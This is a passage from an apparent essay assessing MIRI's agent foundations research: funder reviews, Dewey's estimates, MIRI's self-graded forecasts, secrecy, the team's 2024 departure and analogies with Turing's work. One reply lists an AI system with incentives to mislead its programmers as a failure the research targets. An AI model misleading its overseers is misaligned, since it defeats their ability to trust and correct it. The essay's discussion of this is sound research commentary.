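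Difficulty could not serve as the measure of a result's value either. One reviewer thought a junior professor could reproduce the main ideas of the delays paper in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. Another thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. Soares accepted that the algorithm was easy to come up with. Yudkowsky had told the funder in advance that ideas useful for safe AI would probably look simple. If he was right, a referee who finds a result easy has learned little about its value and still needs another way to assess it.

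### Whether the obstacles were real

Most of the advisers doubted that the papers would help to make AI safe, and they did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has now passed and deep learning still dominates the field, which makes this scenario look more likely today than it did then.

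Both advisers who reviewed the HOL paper doubted that practical AI systems would run into the Löbian obstacle. One expected them to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped. The other thought the obstacle would probably not arise for systems that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. Soares didn't expect AI systems to be theorem provers either, but he argued that heuristics approximate something, and that if that thing fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation will probably fail too.

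One of these advisers was less negative than the overall verdict and rated the work about as promising as the other proposals in the field. The adviser thought it rested on somewhat less plausible assumptions about future AI than other safety research did, but that the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions held.

The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* argued that it pursued the wrong goal. In the adviser's view, a system can be perfectly safe even if it misses some patterns, as long as it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Meeting the paper's conditions doesn't ensure safety, because a system that meets them may still be certain of something false for any length of time, provided that more computation would correct it. The adviser would rather have studied a real algorithm such as Q-learning, a common way of training a system to estimate how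 good its options are. Q-learning makes these estimates systematically too optimistic. Researchers noticed the bias, designed a variant called double Q-learning that removes it, and found that the variant also performed better.

In this example, the fault is in a method that people use, and anyone can measure whether the fix works. The adviser found both features lacking in MIRI's paper. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI. He suspected that the real disagreement was about whether basic research could change how people build AI, and whether safety required such a change. Referees couldn't settle those questions by reading the three papers more closely.

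### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to forecast them. His probabilities for the outside reviews were as follows.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither was much impressed, though one was enthusiastic about the general area |
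| Unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found faults in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Unpublished; reviews of the draft were very mixed overall |
| HOL paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | An "important milestone" |

If each row stands for a single verdict, Soares expected 0.63 good verdicts, and there was one clearly good one. His overall expectation was about right, but he gave the HOL paper, which received that verdict, only a 10% chance of a good review, and the grain of truth paper 40% or more. He thought most readers would not understand the HOL paper and a few would dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had proved impossible. Its one outside reviewer understood it and found it exceptionally well written. That reviewer worked in or near an established field, where researchers already had a sense of what is hard and what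 is new, which may explain why this paper was the easiest to recognise as good.

He also predicted that reviewers would typically accept the mathematics, doubt that it was hard, and not quite understand which problem it was meant to solve. He expected them to object that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications, and they did. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if they found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found faults that needed an answer.

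His forecast that reviewers would not grasp the problem was only partly right. Most of them described the papers' questions accurately, and one explained the puzzle about distant digits of pi as clearly as MIRI ever had. But the reviewers couldn't see why these particular theorems brought a solution closer.

Open Philanthropy recorded that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If unimpressed reviews were equally likely in both cases, they are not evidence that MIRI had failed. But then MIRI could not have used its papers to show competent outsiders that it had succeeded, and a funder would have had to rely on MIRI's own judgement. This is close to Aaronson's complaint that the field had no external check to show when it was wrong.

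### The reversal of 2017

A year later, Open Philanthropy changed course and recommended \$3.75 million over three years. That was \$1.25 million a year, not far below the figure it had turned down in 2016. It gave two main reasons. It had since made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction.

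The reviewer was an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. In 2016 the funder had found nobody of comparable standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It said it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review, but this one added to a case that already included MIRI's history and unusual perspective. On balance, the opinions of the funder's advisers still left it sceptical, but it considered the claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" much more robust than before.

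So at least one highly qualified outsider recognised logical induction as an achievement. The earlier verdicts also look a little different in light of this review, because logical induction grew out of the two papers on logical uncertainty that the 2016 reviewers had found unimpressive. Before the reviews, Soares had given a 70% chance that Christiano would regard the two papers together as legitimate progress. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two notions of good reasoning, and could imagine becoming more excited if that worked out. The referees were judging steps towards a result they had not seen, and researchers who are still trying to state a problem will produce many such steps. But one success doesn't show that MIRI's other unimpressive papers were leading anywhere, and one reviewer's enthusiasm is limited evidence.

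### Dewey's 20% and 10%

The two grant decisions left out most of the detailed reasoning about the agenda. Dewey (2017) gave his own reasoning in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He was convinced by MIRI's starting point, that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI system should reason and that people who build a powerful system without understanding it should be very worried. But after more than 100 hours of conversations and drafts, he and his colleagues still could not write a detailed case for the research that they found persuasive. He fell back on the simple argument that the research was basic science, which has an outstanding record of finding important truths nobody could have predicted.

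His probabilities are easy to misread, because both assume that the research succeeds. Let $H$ be the claim that it would significantly help researchers to build aligned systems around the time when advanced AI first becomes possible. Then his estimates were roughly

$$P(H \mid \text{mature theory, little other safety research}) \approx 0.2,$$
$$P(H \mid \text{mature theory, a reasonable amount of other safety research}) \approx 0.1.$$

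Dewey regarded the 10% as the relevant figure for decisions. Neither number is his probability that MIRI would solve its problems. If MIRI had an even chance of developing a mature theory, for instance, the chance that it would develop one and that the theory would help would be 5%. His main doubt was therefore whether even a complete answer would be useful for real systems.

He had looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and had found none. AIXI was the obvious candidate. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. He also thought that the axioms might be too hard to approximate in practice, or might use concepts too different from those that explain how neural networks behave.

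The drop from 20% to 10% reflects an alternative he drew largely from Christiano, in which developers could train a system directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If people approved every step of its reasoning, a disastrous decision would have to come from a series of approved steps. He thought it about 75% likely that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's, but granted that his arguments were loose and that little work had been done on the approach.

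Dewey also took the shortage of enthusiastic AI researchers as evidence against the agenda, because he would expect a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science. He thought the same inference failed for MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure that this work was a significant step forward, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain the lack of enthusiasm for the rest of the agenda this way, because the philosophers he knew of who had seriously studied the decision theory thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers for the rest. The positive review of logical induction weakens that contrast somewhat, but it came from one person.

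### Soares's reply and the discussion that followed

Replying under Dewey's essay, Soares accepted most of the summary but changed its emphasis. He said MIRI worried about early design decisions that seem minor and are hard to undo, not that every small bug in an AI system would cause a catastrophe. He compared these decisions to one made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security holes decades later.

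He also denied that each problem on the list was meant to prevent a particular failure. MIRI had no specific accident in mind when it worked on logical uncertainty, and wanted a general understanding of how advanced systems reason. This explains how the work could apply to real systems, but only in very general terms. When Dewey asked for examples of failures that the research would address, the reply on MIRI's behalf listed several, such as a system with incentives to mislead its programmers, and added that there usually isn't a simple relationship between an open problem and a failure.

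Soares's most important point was that researchers often need basic theory, of the kind Shannon, Turing and Bayes provided, before they can know which formal tools suit a problem or whether they are getting closer to a solution. If he is right, it was unreasonable to expect MIRI to have a success test at the start, because producing one was part of the research. A commenter similarly said that this research was more about defining problems than solving them. But researchers who were making no progress could give the same defence. It becomes convincing only when they produce the theory and people can use it to judge later work, as they could with logical induction.

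Another commenter suggested that such theory might help in a more modest way, as temporal logic helps engineers. When several processes in a computer change the same data, they can corrupt it, or each can wait forever for another to finish. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements exactly, such as that every process that requests access will eventually get it, and to check designs against them. Temporal logic doesn't describe the whole system or make it efficient, but it removes one kind of confusion. A partial theory might likewise be enough, which answers part of Dewey's worry about complete descriptions.

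Some commenters thought the comparison with Christiano's approach was unfair. One argued that his ideas might look better only because fewer people had criticised them, and pointed out that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete. He was already writing code that people could examine, whereas he thought one of MIRI's ideas about human values had not drawn similar objections because it was too vague.

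Another critic objected that the research had "no empirical feedback mechanisms" and wanted theory papers to propose experiments that could prove them wrong. Dewey thought more feedback was possible than people assumed. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, has to estimate the result of a search too large to complete, which is a kind of logical uncertainty. Dewey suggested using MIRI's theory to work out how such a system might fail.

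In 2020 *Plausible cases for HRAD work* found it unclear even what the two sides disagreed about, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still described the research as one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety. People still cite Dewey's essay, and a retrospective on the forum LessWrong linked to it in August 2026. But the papers the referees read are now about a decade old, and none of the referees had seen the embedded agency sequence, the corrected solution to the grain of truth problem or the recent theorems about trust.

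## The researchers' own forecasts and explanations of slow progress

Open Philanthropy's referees reviewed a handful of papers once. For each year from 2015 to 2018, MIRI's researchers forecast the grades they would give their own progress, then graded it.

### Four years of forecasts

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) explains the scale, on which 1 means "limited" progress, 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". The grade depends mainly on the year's most important result. It includes work not yet written up, but excludes work that MIRI expected to keep private for the near future.

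Soares made the forecasts for 2015 to 2017, and he and Garrabrant graded the outcomes. In the table, the first number is the forecast and the second is the grade.

| Topic in the 2014 agenda | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
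| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts were exactly right, but some of the others missed by a lot. Soares expected very little progress on Vingean reflection in 2016 and 2017, and it scored a 4 both times. The misses add up to 14 points. Guessing 3 every time would have missed by 17 in total, so Soares's knowledge of the field helped him only slightly to predict which problems would see progress.

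The forecasts look more accurate under the categories that MIRI adopted in 2018, which put most of the last three topics under "robust delegation". In 2016 Soares had expected too little progress on Vingean reflection and too much on the other two. For the combined category, the forecast was 3 and the grade was 4. MIRI pointed this out but said that the original misses should count as several failed predictions.

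Garrabrant took over the forecasts for 2018, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives his grades.

| Category | Forecast | Grade | A main piece of public work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 | A Bayesian version of logical induction, not yet written up |
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 | A prisoner's dilemma in which programs must pay to model each other |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 | A solution to one version of the tiling problem, for logical inductors |
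| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 | A forthcoming paper on learned systems that contain optimisers of their own |
| Other | 2 | 2 | *Embedded Agency* |

No category beat its forecast, and three of the five fell short. But MIRI had kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant expected when he made the forecasts, and it warned readers not to treat the grades as a measure of its overall progress. MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

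### Whether the grades are a success test

A forecast can serve as a success test if it specifies the result that would count, as Garrabrant's Benford test did. "Modest progress in decision theory" does not specify a theorem, and the forecasters also did the grading. The forecasts and grades were insiders' impressions, but they took some discipline, because Soares and Garrabrant wrote their expectations down first and MIRI published the misses.

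The grades in the 2018 review depended partly on judgement about which year to count a result under. Sam Eisenstat had found a Bayesian solution to one of the basic problems that had pushed researchers towards non-Bayesian methods such as logical induction. Garrabrant thought this deserved a 2, but he counted it under 2017, when Eisenstat produced it, rather than 2018, when the write-up appeared. If he had counted it under 2018, that year's grade for embedded world-models would presumably have been 2 instead of 1.

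The other result was the Bayesian version of logical induction. Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen built a prior that trusts the beliefs of a logical inductor, which has to keep supplying those beliefs. The researchers could not say whether this solved their problem. MIRI wrote that one could view it as evidence that true Bayesian logical induction is possible, or as a warning to be careful about what "Bayesian" means, because the solution was "arguably cheating" and might not have any new desirable properties.

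MIRI's grades also differed from outside assessments. MIRI gave logical uncertainty and naturalized induction the top grade for both 2015 and 2016, while Open Philanthropy's reviewers found its papers on logical uncertainty from about that time unimpressive. The 2016 grade presumably reflects logical induction, which the outside referees had not seen. The 2015 grade may partly reflect reflective oracles, which MIRI lists under the same heading. Logical induction and reflective oracles both later won praise, so MIRI may have recognised good work early, though nobody else could have confirmed this from the grades.

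### Three accounts of the method

Yudkowsky wrote down his views on research method before the 2016 reviews, and Soares attached excerpts to his own comments on the reviews. According to Yudkowsky, the main benefit comes from stating a problem clearly enough for people to see that it is open. By this standard a paper can succeed without solving anything, and outsiders can help judge it by whether they come to see the problem. The Löbian obstacle does fairly well, since the advisers who read the HOL paper questioned its relevance rather than its clarity.

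Soares described the method as following gaps in existing theory to see where they lead. A gap is often easy to recognise because the theory gives an absurd answer or none, as when the five-and-ten problem produces $0/0$. It is harder to know when someone has filled one. Garrabrant gave a related explanation of why MIRI spent so long on agents that act only on proofs. He thought most people would have rejected the model because real agents look nothing like theorem provers. MIRI kept using it because it wanted to understand agency in general, and proof-based agents were the ones it could establish something about.

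In the 2018 post for MIRI that made deconfusion the aim, Soares was more specific about what counts as progress. He valued the logical induction paper because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody could write one down. No particular theorem or algorithm in the paper excited him.

This suggests that outsiders can also judge progress by asking whether anyone can now write down a theory where nobody could before. By this test, work on logical uncertainty and on agents that predict one another has made progress, but work on logical counterfactuals has not. The test is rough because someone has to decide whether the probabilities are sensible, but the seventeen properties listed by Garrabrant and colleagues made that decision much less arbitrary for logical induction.

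The three accounts agree that a paper can be valuable without solving a problem, but they differ in how easily an outsider could notice failure. Other mathematicians can try to solve a crisply stated problem, but if the product is the researchers' own understanding, they have to convey it before anyone else can judge it. Soares admitted that the papers he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of saying what had confused him beforehand, and he apologised. That may partly explain why referees kept asking why MIRI had chosen these theorems.

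He also wrote that some new research MIRI had started seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did. He admitted that for agent foundations, MIRI had needed recruits whose research taste matched its own extremely closely, and that it knew how to speed the work up only by adding a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. When a problem has a definite statement and an agreed test of success, a good mathematician with different tastes can still solve it. If MIRI needed people who shared its taste, much of the work must have consisted of deciding what to prove. This admission from the programme's defenders is some of the best evidence for the critics' charge.

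### Keeping results private

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. He argued that a better understanding of how minds work might help people build powerful AI sooner, and that it is hard to predict which ideas will do so. Writing for outsiders also takes time, and he thought half-confused notes would be of little use to them. He added that researchers reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where nobody had to worry beforehand about whether an idea was safe to share.

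He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get comments from scientists elsewhere, and show donors that its work deserved support. MIRI was therefore giving up some of the outside checks that critics already thought it lacked.

In 2018, Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI still called the paper forthcoming in May 2019. The agenda had posed the problem in public, but without the paper outsiders could not check whether Soares had solved it.

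### What failed in 2020

MIRI's new research was mainly a software project, and people often confuse its failure with a failure of agent foundations. Almost all current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system performs well. The resulting system is hard to understand. From 2017, MIRI looked for a different basis for powerful AI that would be transparent from the start. Its researchers wrote a lot of code, much of it in Haskell, and published almost none of the technical details.

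In 2018 Soares reported that none of the people involved expected this research to die out soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the domain was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* announced that it was scaling back these projects and looking for "new angles of attack".

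MIRI did not scale back agent foundations at that point. Its 2020 update named two theoretical projects, Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* and Kosoy and Alex Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*, as its most interesting public research of the year. The standard model takes the boundary between agent and environment as given, but in Cartesian frames the boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. MIRI added that progress often stalls because researchers are using the wrong concepts or have no simple formalism in which to test their intuitions.

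The failed project is still evidence about the judgement of the people who ran it. Soares and Yudkowsky, who also had a large say in judging which theoretical work was promising, had felt they could tell from the engineering research what to do next. Within about two years they had given up on it as their main effort. A researcher's sense of being on the right path is therefore weak evidence of progress, at least when nobody outside can examine the work.

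### The end of the team

The verdict later broadened. A colleague at MIRI said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to make it the organisation's focus. When someone expressed surprise, the colleague said the work had produced results, but too slowly to matter before advanced AI arrived. Other researchers at MIRI were still pursuing the older programmes. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had checked the colleague's account.

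During 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that MIRI could still contribute most through research in the longer run, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation.

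In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its kind of work could yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or letting it operate as a separate group that raised its own restricted funds through MIRI, but decided on a complete separation. They praised some of the team's work as "stellar".

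Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" in the discussion of a fundraiser by MIRI (2025). He said it had produced a lot of good research and ideas now basic to discussions of agency. He thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He is not neutral about his employer, but he clearly judges the two efforts separately.

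### Slow compared with what

In 2020 and 2024, MIRI's leaders compared the speed of research with a deadline. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about how long AI would take to reach a general human level. Their median answer was 9 years and their mean was 14.6. The grain of truth problem took 22 years to solve, even though it had a clear test of success. Research at that pace would miss most of these deadlines even if its questions were well posed.

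So the decision to close the team is mainly evidence about what MIRI's leaders expected from AI. GPT-4 did not refute a theorem or make any of the 2014 problems less clear. But progress on several of those problems was also slow by MIRI's own grades, and people have offered several explanations for this.

### Ill-posed problems

If vague questions held the research back, progress should have been fastest where the questions were clearest. The average grades for 2015 to 2017 fit this fairly well. Vingean reflection, whose obstacle and paradox were stated precisely, averages 3.7. Decision theory, where nobody could define logical counterfactuals, averages 3.0. Error tolerance, which includes the still informal notion of corrigibility, averages 1.3, as does value specification.

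Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction have the highest average, 4.0. In 2014, logical uncertainty was arguably as ill-posed as most of the other topics, yet logical induction followed within about two years. Researchers can evidently make fast progress on a problem that is poorly stated at first.

Low average grades may also mean that few people worked on a topic that year, since MIRI said that its forecasts were partly a guide to how it planned to allocate its researchers' time. The published grades are not enough to separate the two causes.

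How researchers responded to their own results is better evidence that the problems were vague, since vague problems should lead to arguments about whether a result counts. The researchers could not decide whether the Bayesian version of logical induction was cheating, and they wrote new tests for agents that trust their successors after the first constructions had passed the old tests. Sabien also observed that MIRI's smaller and clearer projects had worked out more often than its larger or vaguer ones, though he was considering all of MIRI's activities, including a book.

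### Too few people

In 2021, Garrabrant thought that MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, counting only those whose work was public enough for outsiders to judge their progress. That comes to about forty person-years of work, spread across more than a dozen problems.

Two years after the agent foundations agenda appeared, MIRI (2016) decided to split its time between that agenda and a new one on machine learning, led by Taylor. The engineering research began the following year.

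Money was not the main limit in the later years. MIRI spent about \$2.1 million in 2017, \$3.75 million in 2018 and somewhat more than \$7.4 million in 2020. But in 2018 it was recruiting mainly for its engineering research, which benefited more from a large team and needed skills that were easier to find. If MIRI had spent the same money on agent foundations, it would still have had to find mathematicians who shared its taste. The shortage of people therefore resulted partly from how the problems were posed.

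The wider field has grown a lot since. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of 620 full-time staff in technical AI safety, where an earlier model had predicted 484. It lists MIRI under agent foundations with ten staff and gives 2024 as its year of closure, although MIRI still exists and lost only its research team. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in the previous year's edition. Its compilers also searched harder, and they spent only about two hours on each entry, so the review is a better measure of how much people are writing than of how good the work is.

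Little of this growth has reached MIRI's former team through MIRI. MIRI (2024) expected to spend \$5.6 million that year, and Sabien says that recent donations have paid for work such as governance research and the book. Demski had to look for funding elsewhere, and reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been without a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He set up a page for small monthly donations, but a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then offered to earn a salary. A list of organisations can easily miss researchers in this position, so the present size of agent foundations is hard to establish.

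Those who want the field to grow disagree about what would attract people. In one dialogue, mattmacdermott proposed sending junior people who know the alignment literature to assist established scientists in related fields. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that academics join when a problem looks tractable, interesting and open to the particular methods they have mastered. If he is right, stating the problem clearly is also the best way to recruit. One reader was disappointed that the participants had discussed mentoring and grants without naming any technical problem. The reader suggested one, finding a sound notion of a goal with limited scope, but admitted that nobody could yet say precisely what conditions such a notion should satisfy.

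### Secrecy and lost staff

Demski thinks secrecy slowed the research significantly, because private work lacks the feedback that public work gets. He acknowledges that some people at MIRI disagree. He also says there was always an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what would happen.

If he is right about the feedback, progress should have slowed once the policy took effect. The public grades fell in 2018, but they cover only what MIRI disclosed, so they would have fallen even if the private work had gone well. The grade for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction had dropped from 5 to 2 in 2017, before MIRI announced the policy. The policy also can't explain why decision theory earned no more than a 3 in any of the three years before it. Secrecy probably made the later work harder to judge and may have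 slowed it, but it doesn't account for the problems that were stuck from the beginning.

Garrabrant divides MIRI's work on agency into three periods, led by Yudkowsky until 2013, by Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and by himself from 2017. He says the staff changed almost completely each time. The central topic also changed, from agents that reason about themselves to agents embedded in their environment, and then to abstraction. Each change probably set the work back, as new people learned what their predecessors knew and started on their own questions.

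The grades show no such pattern. The two best years for logical uncertainty came soon after the change of 2014. Progress on that topic slowed after the next change, but Vingean reflection received another 4. There is better evidence that the 2024 departure disrupted research. Demski says that discussions about the team's future took up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by applications and job-hunting. But he kept working on the same programme, and his paper with Hsia and Rapoport on trust between agents appeared the next year.

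### Plain difficulty

Hard problems should remain difficult even after researchers state them exactly, and several of these did, including the grain of truth problem and the Löbian obstacle, which clearer wording would not have removed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold an extreme version of the view that the problems are hard. They believe that people should not attempt to align AI at their present level of intelligence, and should first enhance human minds and let the resulting smarter people work on it.

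mattmacdermott draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Agency seems to him like the kind of subject that ought to have a good mathematical theory, and so few people have spent time looking for one that there is not much evidence against it.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher with a similar programme, agreed that MIRI's record was weak evidence of difficulty, but for a different reason. He thought MIRI had for most of its history concentrated on agents that reason about themselves, rather than aiming directly at a general theory of agents that would cover bacteria as well as people. He expected self-reasoning to become much easier to understand once that more basic theory existed. If he was right, the problems could have been clear enough, but MIRI worked on them in the wrong order.

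Garrabrant replied that the two programmes were closer than Wentworth supposed. He said Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as he would if MIRI had spent half as long on Wentworth's programme. Based on the number of researchers, Garrabrant estimated that as about twenty years of one person's work, and he did not think it should change Wentworth's expectations by much.

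## Comparisons with the history of science

Agent foundations has a short record, so people who argue about it often compare it with older sciences. Soares, for example, told Dewey that researchers needed the kind of theory that Shannon, Turing and Bayes provided. Rice and Manheim describe the general argument that people were once totally confused about infinity, electromagnetism and how humans and animals came to exist, but later found theories that let them reason coherently about all three. On this argument, the same may happen with agents, counterfactuals and logical uncertainty.

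### A field between mathematics and science

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares the field to the theory of computation. Like a scientist, he wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, but he works almost entirely by mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. He thinks this can succeed because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. He admits that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

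When people ask Altair which experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. A chemist needs measurements because everyday observations fit many theories of matter. But Altair thinks that decades of living among agents have given him enough information about them, and that he lacks only understanding. He also says that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand, and that powerful agents would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He wrote this in August 2025, and his claim about existing models is likely to date faster than the rest of his argument because it depends on what those models can do.

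According to *Agent foundations*, Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards a computing machine. But the contemporaries of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical general-purpose computer in the 1830s, could have done so without transistors if they had thought it urgent. Altair adds that theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer, that cosmologists explained the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and that physicists got nuclear reactions mostly right on the first attempt.

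These last examples are weaker than they look because the theorists had data, even if they had not yet built the machine or could not intervene in what they studied. Quantum computing relies on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades. Cosmologists cannot rerun the early universe, but they have telescopes and can measure the radiation it left behind. The builders of the first reactor had measured how neutrons behave and had built a series of smaller test piles. Computation is the only one of Altair's examples in which the theorists seem to have needed no measurements.

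### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

The longest reply to Altair came from a commenter who does not work on AI safety and whose account is now anonymous. They objected that people hear about elegant mathematics that later proved useful, but "you don't hear about stuff that's left in the dustbin of history". They said most pure mathematics will never have a practical use. The story that Einstein trusted general relativity before astronomers had tested it is open to the same objection. It is one memorable case, and it comes from physics, which may be a poor guide to the study of agents.

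The objection is about which probability the history gives us. Let $C$ mean that a field began with questions nobody could state, and $S$ that it succeeded. Stories about infinity and electromagnetism suggest that $P(C \mid S)$ is high. But someone deciding whether to support agent foundations needs

$$P(S \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(C)}.$$

Suppose that ten fields succeeded and eight of them began in confusion. If sixteen fields in total began in confusion, half of those succeeded, but if eight hundred did, only 1% succeeded. A history that covers only successful fields would include the same eight cases either way, so it can't show how often confused fields succeed.

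Another commenter, aysja, replied that many basic concepts came from thinking rather than experiment. Her examples include Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. She added that most experiments come to nothing too, and that a low success rate may be acceptable when the successes are valuable enough. That is a fair argument for funding speculative work, but it would apply equally to ill-posed problems, so it doesn't help show that these problems were well-posed.

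The anonymous commenter answered that scientists had used experiments to correct the theories on aysja's list, and that experiments are for discarding failed ideas. Someone who never runs one can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing. Altair replied that he had meant only that he doesn't currently run experiments, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After more than three years he didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. This is a reasonable account of early research, but it also means that no outside test could yet show that his work had gone wrong.

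Mateusz Bagiński, who found the essay largely persuasive, suggested that a theory of agents might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers prove some neat results but also have to observe and simulate. His example is Kleiber's law, which says roughly that an animal's energy use $B$ grows with its mass $M$ as

$$B \propto M^{3/4}.$$

An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Max Kleiber found this pattern in measurements in the 1930s. Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived it from the way branching networks, such as blood vessels, supply a body. Theorists might never have looked for a derivation without the measurements.

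### What Turing had to define

Altair wrote that Turing developed his theory so that people could build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted this. As dsj remembered Andrew Hodges's biography, Turing wanted to solve a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The title of Turing's 1936 paper supports the commenters, since it mentions an application to Hilbert's "Entscheidungsproblem", or decision problem.

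Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had stated the problem in a logic textbook in 1928. They wanted a procedure to determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is valid, meaning true however one interprets its terms. Logicians already had such procedures for some kinds of formula. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim had in effect given one for formulas whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, as "is red" does.

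The question was definite enough for anyone who hoped for a positive answer. A logician who found a procedure could write it down, and others could follow it and check the proof that it always worked, without needing a general definition of "procedure". But a proof that no procedure exists has to cover every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, and in 1928 no one could say exactly what counted as a procedure.

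Alonzo Church proposed a definition in terms of the lambda calculus, his formal language for functions, and used it to give a negative answer in 1936, shortly before Turing. Turing, who had learned of the problem about a year earlier from Max Newman's lectures in Cambridge, asked what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper. He argued that the person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. A simple machine that reads and writes on a tape can therefore reproduce every step. Turing's definition convinced Kurt Gödel, who had not found Church's convincing.

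Once "procedure" meant "Turing machine", the negative answer followed by an argument that in modern form goes like this:

1. Every machine has a finite description, which another machine can read as input.
2. Suppose some machine $D$ can tell, for every machine $M$, whether $M$ will eventually halt when it reads its own description.
3. Build a machine $C$ that reads the description of $M$, consults $D$, and halts exactly when $D$ reports that $M$ will not halt. If $C$ reads its own description, it halts exactly when it doesn't halt. So $D$ cannot exist.
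4. For any machine $M$, write a formula $A_M$ that describes its rules and starting position, and another, $H_M$, that says it reaches a halting state. One can do this so that
$$M \text{ halts} \iff (A_M \to H_M) \text{ is valid}.$$
5. A machine that could decide validity could therefore do the job of $D$, so no machine can decide validity.

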